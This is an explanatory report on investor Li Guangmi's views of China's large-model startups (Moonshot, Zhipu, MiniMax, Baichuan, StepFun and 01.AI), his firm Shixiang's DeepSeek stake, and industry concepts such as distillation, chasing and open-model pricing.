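# Li Guangmi on China's large-model startups: Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and their peers

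## Li Guangmi and the six startups

Li Guangmi (李广密) is a Chinese technology investor and the founder and chief executive of Shixiang (拾象), an investment and research firm in Beijing. He also comments regularly on the companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of his commentary is about six Chinese startups that raised large sums to build such models: Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Li has discussed which of them could last and how they compare with the American labs, mostly in Chinese and often on hours-long podcasts.

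### Li's career and his firm

Li came to AI through venture capital. According to F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, a profile in a third-party investor directory, he joined Sequoia China's technology, media and telecoms team after graduating in 2015 and founded Shixiang in late 2019. The directory is the only source for these dates. Sequoia China, now called HongShan, is one of the country's largest venture firms. The profile's short biography mentions no work on building models, so Li's authority comes from being a well-placed observer.

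Shixiang invests in technology companies that are already large, whereas most venture firms back founders at the very start. It either joins a funding round or buys shares from an existing shareholder. F4 Fund lists Shixiang as having $1.5 billion in assets and 11 to 50 employees, with offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong and a presence in Silicon Valley. Its money comes from Chinese internet companies and entrepreneurs who want stakes in the world's leading technology firms. Shixiang treats progress in AI capability as the most important variable of the current technology cycle, and it does its own research before investing.

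That business shapes how Li looks at the six startups. His clients can invest in companies anywhere, so a Chinese model company has to compare well with the leading American ones. An early backer of Moonshot or MiniMax would instead have a stake to defend and a founder to support.

People in Chinese AI circles have practical reasons to listen to him. He follows the American laboratories closely and reports on them in Chinese. In January 2025, days after the Hangzhou laboratory DeepSeek startled the industry with its R1 model, he brought together dozens of researchers, investors and practitioners for a closed-door discussion. Shixiang's *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (2025) summarises it. He spoke at the AI Day of his former employer, HongShan, in June 2025, and in 2026 his firm got into DeepSeek's first two outside funding rounds, which many investors wanted to join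 but could not. All of this shows that he has access, but not whether his forecasts were accurate.

### The six companies, and why DeepSeek was not one of them

Two of the six existed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019, among them the professor Tang Jie and Zhang Peng, the company's chief executive. Zhipu released GLM-130B, a large bilingual model, in 2022 and the chatbot ChatGLM in 2023. Yan Junjie, a former executive at the computer-vision company SenseTime, started MiniMax in late 2021. Its first product was Glow, an app in which people chatted with characters they had created.

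The other four date from 2023, when ChatGPT had shown investors what such a model could do.

- Yang Zhilin, a language-model researcher with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI. It launched the chatbot Kimi that October and promoted it on the length of the documents it could take in.
- Wang Xiaochuan, who had earlier built the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan. Its first release was a small model, Baichuan-7B, which anyone could download.
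- Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded StepFun, which presented its Step-1 models to the public in March 2024.
- Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's China business and a well-known venture investor, founded 01.AI. Its first model was Yi-34B.

The founders had different goals. Cao Xi, whose firm Monolith put $30 million into Moonshot, credits Yang with a very clear vision of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and making consumer products along the way (高, 2026, *“中国第二好”的投资人 投了DeepSeek*). AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can.

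Chinese journalists called the companies the "six little dragons" or "six tigers" of large models. The first name is easily confused with the "six little dragons of Hangzhou", a group of technology companies from that city that includes DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree. DeepSeek was never one of the six model startups.

The reason is that the six lived on money from outside investors. TrendForce describes DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, as having run without external capital on the profits of its parent, High-Flyer Quant, a hedge fund that trades by computer model. *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？* (叶, 2026) reports that High-Flyer's assets under management passed 100 billion yuan in 2021, and sums up DeepSeek's habits while it relied on High-Flyer's money as no fundraising, no commercialisation and no investor roadshows. A startup that must raise its next round within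 a year or so has to show investors something by then, usually users or revenue. Liang didn't have to, so he could let his researchers work on the model and leave the business for later. None of the six founders had that freedom to the same degree. DeepSeek gave up part of this arrangement in 2026, when it took outside money for the first time.

### Terms that recur in Li's remarks

All six set out to build foundation models. These are large AI models trained on broad data, so that a single one can support many products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service tools. A company that only builds products can rent someone else's model. Building one is expensive, chiefly because of pretraining, the first and usually costliest stage, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. Pretraining uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The industry calls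 this processing capacity "compute".

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model tries tasks and gets a reward for good results. Participants in Li's January 2025 discussion described how DeepSeek did this with R1. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, because it may need a dozen to get even one right answer. A program checks the answers against the known solution, and training makes the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can check the answers. The starting model has to be good already, because it can't learn from this process if it never succeeds.

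Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used R1's answers to improve much smaller models. The technique saves a lot of work, but according to the summary of the January discussion, it makes the student model's answers less varied, and the student is unlikely to surpass the strongest model this way.

Chasing, an important term in Li's circle, means reproducing an advance already shown to work, whereas exploring means searching for the next one. Chasing is easy to confuse with distillation, but distilling a rival's model is only one way to chase. A lab may also work out the method from a published paper and train from scratch, which takes far more skill and teaches the team more. A company can explore in one field and chase in another.

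An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, though its makers may keep the training data private. Giving a model away attracts developers quickly, but it also lets other companies sell access to the same model. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. For example, it might find a bug in a program, rewrite the code, run the tests and try again. Annualized recurring revenue is current subscription and usage income projected over a full year. A company that takes in 10 million yuan of this income in a month would report 120 million, even if it had earned almost nothing the month before and was about to lose half its customers.

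### Where Li's views are on record

The best source for Li's own opinions is 张小珺商业访谈录, a podcast of long interviews that the business journalist Zhang Xiaojun has hosted since April 2022. Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录* lists 161 episodes, the latest from October 2026, and gives their usual length as two to seven hours. Li is the recurring guest in one of its series, the "global large-model quarterly" (全球大模型季报), where he and Zhang discuss recent events in the industry. The episodes are dated, and Li has time to explain his reasons in his own words. But Zhang chooses the titles and often puts propositions to him that he accepts only in part, so a written summary can easily confuse her statements with his. Li is also likely to think aloud in conversations this long, so a guess he makes once is weaker evidence of his opinion than a view he repeats for a year.

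Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) is Shixiang's publication. F4 Fund calls it the firm's open research brand and credits it with nearly 200 long reports and its own podcast. Zhong Kaiqi, who leads AI research at Shixiang, writes and presents some of the work with Li. Its articles are fair evidence of the firm's views, but they are evidence of Li's own views only where he signs them or speaks in them. The firm also publishes quarterly reports on AGI, which are easy to mistake for the quarterly conversations with Zhang. The August 2025 report covered the diverging plans of the leading laboratories and sketched an illustrative portfolio of AI companies, discussing Anthropic among others. The portfolio showed how an investor might divide money and does not establish that Shixiang owned Anthropic shares.

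Press interviews and conference talks are the next best sources. A direct quotation in a dated interview is as good as a line from the podcast, except that an editor has usually cut the qualifications around it. Headlines and paraphrases are weaker evidence.

The events Li hosted are the weakest evidence of his own views. The summary of the January 2025 discussion names him as organiser but doesn't identify who made each point, even though several are in the first person ("I guess", "I don't really believe"). One point recommends distillation as a short-term way forward, while another warns that a lab that only distils may be stuck when the next generation of technology arrives. Li may have agreed with either or both. He also moderated a panel at the AGI-Next conference in Beijing in January 2026, where his questions show what he thought worth asking, but the answers are the panellists' own.

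### What Shixiang owns

Research for this report found no disclosed Shixiang holding in any of the six startups, but the firm may still have one. F4 Fund reports that Shixiang has put more than $1 billion into over 20 companies, but names only four: ByteDance, SpaceX, Epic Games and DeepSeek. A stake in one of the six would not be odd for a DeepSeek investor, since Monolith has backed both DeepSeek and Moonshot.

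Two of the four named companies, ByteDance and DeepSeek, compete directly with the six startups. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, develops its own models and runs the chatbot Doubao. The public record on DeepSeek is unusually detailed.

Shixiang joined DeepSeek's first outside round in June 2026. 叶 relays press reports that it contributed about 1.5 billion yuan (roughly $210 million) to a round of some 51 billion yuan; several of the larger investors she asked about the deal did not reply. Company filings offer firmer evidence for the second round, in which new investors put their money in through a partnership. In November, 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, found in the registry entries that a Shixiang fund holds 3.3479 percent of that partnership. The partnership owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek's operating company, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), so the fund's indirect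 stake from that round is about 0.58 percent.

The filings do not give the price, but Tencent's stake allows an estimate. Tencent holds 9.5653 percent of the same partnership, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, cites market reports that Tencent paid about 10 billion yuan. If every investor paid the same rate, the Shixiang fund paid about 3.5 billion. Adding the first round brings its total to about 5 billion yuan, or some $700 million, equal to nearly half the $1.5 billion in assets that the directory lists for the whole firm. Much of the money presumably came from clients who invested specifically for this purpose. DeepSeek had not commented on the amounts.

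Under the reported terms of DeepSeek's first round, investors' money is locked in for five years, 高 writes, and they have no vote. In return, they see financial information that outsiders do not and have priority in later rounds. Shixiang therefore cannot steer DeepSeek or sell its stake quickly, but it may know things about the company that Li's listeners do not.

Li's comments on DeepSeek in early 2025 came more than a year before his firm's first reported investment in it. Since June 2026, his firm has had a great deal of money at stake when he talks about DeepSeek or the startups that compete with it. His comments on ByteDance are harder to judge because the directory gives no date for that investment. Shixiang may have held the shares throughout the years in which Li was comparing ByteDance with the six startups.

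## What a model startup needs to survive, in Li's account

By the end of 2025, Li was telling AI startups that they needed data their competitors lacked, as well as a model with good general abilities. He also thought that a company spending heavily on models needed a very popular product, because the leading labs kept overtaking one another. These views followed two years in which the main training method changed and DeepSeek showed how cheaply a lab could catch up.

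### The move to reinforcement learning

In one of their quarterly conversations in 2024, Li and Zhang Xiaojun discussed the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning and the research and commercial prospects of Chinese companies. The move mattered to the six startups because reinforcement learning offered a second way to improve a model. Better pretraining mostly takes more chips and data, and the American laboratories had far more chips. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, but in 2024 its use for reasoning was new, and no company was years ahead. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

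### Explorers and chasers

Li convened a discussion in Beijing on 26 January 2025, and a main topic was how DeepSeek had caught up so fast. Shixiang reported that dozens of people attended, while The Low Down, which published an English version of the notes, reported "more than 10". Shixiang's team wrote the summary, and Zhang Xiaojun published it at Tencent News the next day with light edits. It carries a disclaimer, translated in Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, that the discussion does not represent the views of any particular person or institution.

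Participants compared AI progress to a step function, a graph that stays flat and then jumps. Reaching a new step first is expensive because nobody knows which idea will work. The explorer trains many models, and outsiders never see most of that spending. A chaser already knows what the result looks like, so it can aim for it from the start and check its progress against known signs. Participants estimated that a chaser needs about a tenth of the explorer's compute, but this is a rule of thumb, and the notes give no calculation for it.

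Participants thought that a lab looking for a new direction might do no better with 10,000 GPUs (the specialised chips used for training) than with 1,000, but that 100 would probably be too few because each attempt would take too long. To take an invented example, if one experiment kept 1,000 GPUs busy for a week, it would take at least ten weeks on 100, so the smaller lab could try at most five ideas a year while the larger one could try 52.

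According to the participants, many methods that save compute on a cluster of 2,000 GPUs don't work on 10,000, where stability matters more. A startup that has become good at saving compute may therefore have to learn new methods after it raises money for a larger cluster.

The participants thought reasoning was fairly easy to catch up on because it required no big change to a model's basic design. Catching up with a closed model from scratch on very long texts, or on images and video, would be harder. At least one participant thought R1 was no more efficient than an older method in which a model answers a question 32 times and takes the most common answer. On this view, R1 made existing abilities easier to use but didn't extend them.

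Distillation is often the cheapest way to follow the leading labs, but participants saw a risk beyond less varied answers from the distilled model. A lab that copies o1 or R1 without building its own training tasks and automatic checks becomes increasingly dependent on the model it copies. It can build such checks for mathematics, but most other subjects lack a reliable signal to reward. Someone also suggested that distilling other labs' models well could be a business in itself. That is plausible for a company selling small, cheap models for narrow jobs, since its customers don't need a model that beats OpenAI's.

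### Money for research, and a direction

Participants saw DeepSeek's research culture as its core strength, and they judged a research culture by whether it had enough money and a long time horizon. They argued that a lasting culture needs an important business behind it, such as quantitative trading for DeepSeek or apps for ByteDance.

The six startups would find this advice hard to follow, because building a profitable business to fund their research would take people and chips away from it. The evidence for the advice is also thin. DeepSeek's success shows that a lab with a rich parent can do excellent work, but not that a lab needs one. The participants themselves thought that the American AI labs had poor business models, yet those labs were doing most of the exploring, so investors can evidently fund research for quite a while.

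DeepSeek's staff also made some of the investors in the room reconsider how they judge teams. These investors usually looked for the most senior people, but DeepSeek had mostly hired bright young graduates of Chinese universities, who became better by working together. Participants doubted that poaching one of them would do much damage. If that is right, a startup can do without famous names but has to keep its team together for years.

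The notes end with the claim that vision matters more than technology. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models with o1, while Chinese labs were still reproducing other people's technical solutions. Participants thought the labs would next be set apart by who came up with the next idea as big as reasoning models. "Vision" here seems to mean deciding where to put scarce resources before anyone knows what will work. DeepSeek had made such a decision when it set aside images and video to concentrate on language. Vision is hard to use as a test of survival because every founder claims to have it, and investors find out whose was good only afterwards.

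### How open models limit prices

Even a lab with a good idea has to sell something, and participants expected open models to limit what everyone could charge. If an open model can do 95 percent of what a closed one does, and the closed one is too expensive, customers can use the open one.

To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose an open model costs $1 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and a closed model costs $10. A customer who sends 95 percent of the work to the open model and the rest to the closed one pays an average of 0.95 × $1 + 0.05 × $10 = $1.45 per million tokens, about 85 percent less than with the closed model alone.

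The closed model's maker still receives 50 cents of that $1.45, about a third of the bill for a twentieth of the work. It can survive on revenue from difficult tasks as long as its model stays ahead on them. The open model's maker may be worse off. Other companies can host the same model, so its price tends to fall towards the cost of running it, which leaves little to pay for training the next one.

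The example assumes the customer knows in advance which work is difficult. If not, the customer can try everything on the open model and send only the failures to the closed one, which costs $1 + 0.05 × $10 = $1.50. This is still cheap if checking the answers costs almost nothing.

A small gap in accuracy can matter a lot for agents. Suppose "95 percent" means that the open model gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, the model completes the task only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). A model that gets 99 percent of steps right would complete it 82 percent of the time. Participants said developers had not moved to DeepSeek in large numbers because the leading closed models followed coding instructions better and Anthropic had specially trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use tools.

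Real prices can also be closer together than $1 and $10. Bank of America analysts reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the most expensive Chinese model so far, at half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fortune (2026). At $5 and $10, the same division of work would cost $5.25 on average, saving a little under half.

### Why cheap chasing does not decide who survives

A startup with modest funds can keep a competitive model because chasing costs little, but its rivals can chase just as cheaply. Suppose an explorer spends 100 units to reach a new step, and six chasers then spend 10 each. All six sell much the same thing, so customers pick the cheapest. Prices fall until they barely cover the cost of running the model, and none of the six gets its 10 units back.

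Something similar happened in China. In *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势*, a report for the brokerage Guosen Securities, Zhang and Chen (2026) describe Chinese labs building on DeepSeek's open work and pricing close to cost to win market share. DeepSeek had made it cheaper for all the startups, and the large companies they compete with, to try to catch up.

A chaser also has to spend again to match each advance. If the explorers' next advance costs 1,000 units, matching it at a tenth of the cost still takes 100, as much as the explorers spent on their previous one. The January participants likewise warned that R1 did not mean future training would cost less. The participants estimated that China was three to nine months behind the United States, much less than the two years outsiders had assumed. That gap still gives the leader time to sign up customers while nobody else has a comparable product.

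The explorer and chaser argument helps identify companies too small to keep competing, but it doesn't help rank the others. A startup that wants to outlast these rivals needs something they can't get for the same price.

### Li's answer in December 2025

In 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录's *127. 大模型季报跨年对谈* (2025), the eighth quarterly conversation, Li argued that a model's strengths depend on the data mix chosen at the start of training. His main advice to founders was to go beyond general abilities, work on the data underlying their product, and ask which data they had that others did not.

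This answers the objection to catching up at low cost fairly well. A competitor can learn a training method from a paper, but it has no access to another company's records of how accountants corrected thousands of spreadsheets. But such data usually comes from customers, so a startup needs customers before it has the advantage that is supposed to attract them. A company as large as ByteDance may also collect the same kind of data faster.

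Li also doubted that winning benchmarks was enough. He said that if Meta released another top-scoring model, it would only be handing in its homework. Meta needed a hit on the scale of ChatGPT to justify the $120 billion it would invest the following year. A startup spends far less and needs a far smaller hit, but it too has to turn a brief technical lead into customers who stay.

Li estimated that OpenAI's hit product, ChatGPT, could take in $80 billion from subscriptions in 2030 if it had 4 billion monthly users and a tenth of them paid $200 a year. He thought this reasonable because Microsoft Office has some 300 to 400 million paying users. He added that employers pay for many of those, which makes Office a weaker guide to what individuals will spend on a chatbot.

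Li did not claim to know which startups would win. He said technology was changing too fast, so an investor did best to hold a basket of companies. That strategy is sensible for an investor, but it doesn't help a founder, who has only one company.

### The "next Google"

Another episode in the quarterly series presents ChatGPT, Doubao and Kimi as competing to become "the next Google". Search became a daily habit for billions of people, and Google used their clicks to improve its results, which made it hard for a newcomer to catch up. A chatbot company could hope for the same protection only if its users made its model better.

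Li thought this might happen through online learning, in which a model keeps learning from its use. By December 2025 he saw it as a possible third method after pretraining and reinforcement learning. He put pretraining at 70 to 80 percent and reinforcement learning at 30 to 50 percent, probably meaning how far the labs had developed each. Online learning had barely begun, and he compared it to nuclear fusion, which would be enormous if it worked. He cited the mobile internet as a precedent, saying it was ten times bigger than the PC internet because people used it every day and it absorbed their preferences.

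Zhang and Chen disagree, arguing that user growth strengthens an AI company less than it strengthened internet companies, because human feedback is less useful than automatic checks. If they are right, 100 million users would bring Kimi income and a well-known name but not a much better model, and those users could leave as soon as a rival improved. Zhang and Chen had the stronger case at the time, because reinforcement learning with automatic checks already worked, while Li himself said that online learning might still need better supporting technology, such as models that can take in more text at once.

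Li also thought that OpenAI and newer American labs, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, were all betting on the next big change of method. The January participants made a similar point about vision, but this view is Li's own. The episode opens with a call, most likely his, for Chinese technology companies to buy more GPUs so that young researchers can experiment more. This is in effect an argument for exploring, even though chasing is cheaper.

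### Coding as a first business

Coding is a narrower way to start than a chatbot for everyone. In the December conversation, Li compared both ChatGPT and coding to the books Amazon sold in its early years. Books gave Amazon warehouses, a delivery system and customers, and it then added other goods. A model company could likewise start with one strong product and add data for other skills later. By 14 April 2026, coding was being presented in the quarterly conversation as the second act of AGI.

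Coding suits this plan because reinforcement learning works well on it and companies already pay programmers high salaries. Li was highly confident that existing methods could make models smarter than most office workers. After that, he said, the question would be whether AI or a person was cheaper, and the cost of AI would essentially be the cost of electricity.

A startup may not need to build the whole product. This came up on the panel that Li moderated at AGI-Next, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). In the transcript, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, a panellist says that the model and the product are still developed together for consumer products such as ChatGPT and Doubao, but that the two are separating in business software. The panellist added that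 with coding agents, the tools and context around the model make it productive. Li then asked Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, how this would develop in China. The separation lets a startup supply models to many coding products without making any of them, but the companies that make those products can switch to another supplier.

Three days after the April episode, Zhang and Chen reported that agents had caused a worldwide surge in model use. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models had handled more traffic than American ones for five weeks in a row. The analysts saw value for money as the Chinese models' main advantage. Selling at close to cost can bring a startup the customers and data that Li recommends seeking, but it leaves little money for research.

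## Li on the strategies of Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and the others

Li has said much more about what a model company needs than about which of the six startups has it. His clearest remarks on any of them are about Zhipu, and he made them in January 2026 at a conference that Zhipu co-hosted. He was one of three interviewers in a February 2024 interview about Moonshot. Kimi, MiniMax and Zhipu also came up near the end of 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录's *大模型季报跨年对谈* (2025), but the automatic transcript of his answer is too garbled to show what he thought of them.

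### Moonshot

Overseas Unicorn published its interview with Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, on 21 February 2024. ChinaTalk's English translation, *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, credits the questions jointly to "Tianyi, Penny, and Guangmi". The questions show what Li's team doubted, but none can be taken as Li's own opinion.

Most of the doubts were about OpenAI. The interviewers estimated that it had at least 100,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading training chip. They asked whether a startup with few chips could still reach AGI, and what Moonshot, then almost a year old, could do that OpenAI would not. Late in the conversation they argued that the leading models were both strong and cheap, so the market would probably end up with a few winners.

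Yang's answer was long context, the ability to take in a great deal of text at once. He called Moonshot's version "lossless" because it was supposed to keep the details of a long document and not just the gist. A user could give Kimi 50 résumés, for example, and ask it to pick out the suitable candidates.

Yang also made a broader case for long context from the history of language models. Each new design had lengthened the context, from about five words in word2vec (2013) to several thousand in the first transformers and hundreds of thousands by 2024. Yang expected this to continue until a model could hold a user's entire history with it. The model could then adapt to that person by rereading the history, without any retraining. He thought people would ultimately value AI products for this personalisation.

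The interviewers objected that OpenAI also had some long-context ability. Yang replied that OpenAI was not using it for personalisation, since ChatGPT gave basically the same answer to the same prompt from one day to the next. Asked what would replace the user feedback that improves Google's and Douyin's results, he again said personalised interaction. Earlier, they had asked whether a model company should present itself as pursuing AGI or building an app that everyone uses. Yang said Moonshot wanted both, but conceded that a better base model still helped language models far more than user data did. He believed this would change eventually. A startup that wins users early therefore has to survive until their data becomes valuable.

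By January 2025, Kimi could handle up to 2 million Chinese characters, according to Omaar (2025) in *Moonshot AI*. Processing text that long takes a lot of computation because a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. MiniMax's Hong Kong listing document gives GPT-3's limit as about 2,048 tokens and an early Claude's as 100,000. Filling the longer window takes about 49 times as much text and about 2,400 times as many comparisons.

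The interviewers' objection has held up well. Rivals found ways around the cost, and long context, which made Kimi well known, no longer sets Moonshot apart. Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, a comparison of large open-weight models, lists a context window of a million tokens for recent models from Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun and DeepSeek.

Moonshot's next big step was Kimi K2, an open-weight model built for agents. In *Chinese models*, the software developer Willison dates it to 11 July 2025 and gives its size as 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Moonshot's engineers said in The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025) that K2 relied heavily on DeepSeek's model. So Moonshot was following another company, after two years of trying to be first at something. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* credits K2 with showing that a startup without a hedge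 fund behind it could follow DeepSeek's recipe. But K2 was not a plain copy, and Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Wire China that it reasoned with users and pushed back in ways other models didn't.

K2 also gave Yang's early bet on long context a new use, because an agent has to keep track of a record that grows with every step it takes. In his talk at the AGI-Next conference on 10 January 2026, which ChinaTalk summarises, Yang said K2 could make 200 to 300 tool calls in one task. He named two routes to better agents: long context and token efficiency, which means learning more from the same amount of training text. He said a new training method had doubled token efficiency. He also described a successor design, Kimi Linear, that ran 6 to 10 times faster than the standard method and beat it on long tasks.

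In a 2024 interview, Yang said he was "quite confident" of training a model with 10^26 computing operations within a year. Moonshot reports that K2, released seventeen months after the interview, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 operations for K2. That is about 3 percent of what Yang predicted. K2 was still among the best open models of its day, which supports his claim in the same interview that a lab can make up for scarce compute by improving its design and data.

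Yang gave a talk at AGI-Next but was not on the panel Li moderated, so Li had no chance there to ask him about the change of course. Willison (2026) reported that by November 2026 Moonshot had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro and was promising to release that model's weights too.

### Zhipu

Li questioned Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, on that panel, and introduced Zhipu as having been strong in coding and in research on long-running agents. Li later said that model companies had been so busy catching up on general abilities that they may have neglected exploration. As they caught up, he said, people increasingly expected Zhipu and Qwen, Alibaba's model team, to have their own "Claude moments" in 2026.

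Li had opened the panel by calling Anthropic's model a great source of inspiration for China, because the company had concentrated on enterprise customers, coding and agents while others tried to do everything. A "Claude moment" presumably means a breakthrough that comes from such focus. The remark is the most favourable thing he is on record as saying about any of the six, but it is weak evidence of what he would say in private, because Tang, who had convened the conference, was on the stage, and the technical lead of the other company Li named was there too. The remark is also missing from the other English transcript, by Geopolitechs.

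Zhipu started out selling to institutions, and ChinaTalk describes it as focused on state customers. In *当AI必须展示其盈亏*, an analysis for the research firm Gartner, Sun (2026) calls Zhipu's route "infrastructure-first" and contrasts it with MiniMax's reliance on applications. A government office or a bank may want a model that runs on its own machines and is adapted to its files. Such contracts bring in money early, but each one takes up engineers who could be improving the next model.

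Tang told Li that Zhipu had tried the consumer route too. It hurried to put a chatbot online in 2023, but by the time it launched, around August or September, about a dozen others were already out, and none drew as many users as their makers had hoped. Zhipu had expected chat to replace search, but Google rebuilt its own product around AI. Tang concluded that chat alone didn't solve real problems and that DeepSeek's arrival had ended the contest among chatbots. After "intense internal debates" at the beginning of 2025, Zhipu put everything into coding.

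His talk earlier that day described what this involved. On 28 July 2025 Zhipu released GLM-4.5, which combined reasoning, coding and agent skills in one model. Users soon found that it couldn't build a playable version of Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt. The result was full of bugs, because a working game needs an interface, rules and scoring that fit together. Zhipu then collected many real programming environments and used them for reinforcement learning.

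Tang said the bet on coding had been right. He gave no sales figures but said developers' use of the coding models was already "quite good", although Zhipu had done only a little in the field. The bet fits Li's advice to look for data that others lack, since a lab can learn from users' failed projects which tasks to train on next. But every lab with a coding product gets such data, and larger labs get more.

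Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has a different answer to the worry that a few winners will take everything. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he argues that the market is growing fast enough for several companies and that one of them could take it all only after the technology settles down. Li gave a similar reason for holding a basket of AI companies, saying that the leaders keep changing places. This argument is less comforting for a small company than for an investor, because Zhipu has to keep spending to compete while an investor can move money to whoever is ahead.

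### The split between consumer and business models

Li began the panel by describing what he saw as a change in Silicon Valley, where companies had stopped pursuing every direction and begun to specialise, and asked how Chinese companies would divide. In the Geopolitechs transcript, he names the split between consumer and enterprise models in his question. In ChinaTalk's abridged version, he speaks only of "fragmentation", and Yao Shunyu of Tencent brings up the split. Li chose the topic, but he may not have been the one who introduced the consumer-enterprise distinction.

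Yao's explanation was that most people use a chatbot as a better search engine and can't tell when it improves at advanced mathematics, while in business a stronger model gets more work done. Yao imagined an employee on $200,000 a year with ten tasks a day. The best model, at $200 a month, does eight or nine of them properly, and a weaker one at $20 or $50 does five or six. The employee doesn't know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so someone has to check them all.

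On these figures, the better model costs at most $180 a month more, while the employee costs about $16,700 a month. Three extra tasks out of ten are worth roughly $5,000 of that salary. Even for an employee paid a tenth as much, they would be worth $500, so the more expensive model would still pay for itself if the tasks were equally valuable and the employer could use the time saved.

That is discouraging for Zhipu and Moonshot, whose models are cheaper than the best American ones but usually weaker. Yao added that selling to businesses in China is very hard and that many Chinese coding products have to look for customers abroad. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, said American companies had described to him a huge use of models for coding, which had not yet appeared in China. But not every buyer behaves like Yao's employer: the Chinese models' strong traffic on OpenRouter three months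 later came from developers who could choose among many models and often picked a cheaper one.

### MiniMax

Of these startups, MiniMax focused the most on consumers, and Li has given no clear verdict on it. After Glow, it built Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and Hailuo, which makes short videos from written descriptions. Much of Talkie's audience was outside China. Foreign users gave MiniMax a market where it did not have to compete with ByteDance's Doubao, though it still faced American competitors.

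The company presents this as a matter of principle. In *SHF2026|Mars Xue*, its vice president, Xue (2026), said its slogan is "Intelligence with Everyone" and its goal is to share intelligence with users around the world.

Yao's remarks on the panel suggest a problem with that plan. He said a consumer product's daily user count often has little to do with how intelligent its model is, and that the two sometimes move in opposite directions. Someone who enjoys talking to a character on Talkie may not care whether it can solve harder equations. MiniMax could then keep its users with a modest model, but the apps would give it little reason to pay for a leading one. Video is different because viewers can easily see a model's mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers.

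MiniMax kept working on its general models. The listing document presents its Text-01 model as a notable improvement to attention, the part of a transformer that needs much more computation as texts get longer. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* names MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (which now calls itself Z.ai outside China) as startups that adjusted within months of DeepSeek's R1 and gave open models new momentum. The newer MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has 428 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run it. With models like this, MiniMax is competing with Moonshot and Zhipu for the same developers.

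### StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI

Li did not bring up these three companies on the panel. He may well have assessed them in his many hours of podcasts, but no such statement is available.

StepFun has focused on multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text, and on getting them into phones and cars. Its partners have included the phone maker Oppo and the carmaker Geely. A manufacturer can put StepFun's model in front of millions of people who would never have downloaded its app. But the manufacturer can switch suppliers, and it may keep the data on how people use the device. Larger companies also want these manufacturers as customers. Lin said at AGI-Next that phone makers had asked Alibaba for a model of 3 to 4 billion parameters, because 7 billion was too big and 1.8 billion too small, and that making one was easy. StepFun's Step 5 Preview has 600 billion parameters,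 far too many to run on a phone, so a device would have to reach it over the internet.

Baichuan turned to medicine. Of the six companies' strategies, this best matches Li's advice about data, because clinical records are scarce and hard for competitors to obtain. Participants at his January 2025 discussion pointed out that few subjects outside mathematics and programming have a reliable signal to reward, and medicine shares this problem. For Baichuan-M2, released in August 2025, the company built simulated patients from anonymised medical records and had a second system write criteria for scoring the model's answers. But a simulated patient can't show whether the advice would have helped a real one, and hospitals may prefer to keep their records to themselves.

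01.AI stopped competing to train the largest models in early 2025 and now builds services for businesses on models from other companies, including DeepSeek. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, took part in a February 2026 broadcast that presented 2026 as "year zero" for companies deploying teams of agents. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026) records the argument that agents are most valuable in business. Because 01.AI can switch to whichever open model is best, it benefits when a rival releases a better one. But it no longer has a leading model of its own to sell, and other software firms can build on the same open models.

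### Whether general agents are an opening for startups

On the panel, Li asked Lin whether general-purpose agents, which take on almost any task, were an opportunity for startups, or whether model companies would inevitably build good ones themselves. The example they discussed was Manus, a popular agent built on other companies' models. Moonshot and Zhipu count as model companies here, so an answer that favoured model companies would be good news for them, at least against firms like Manus.

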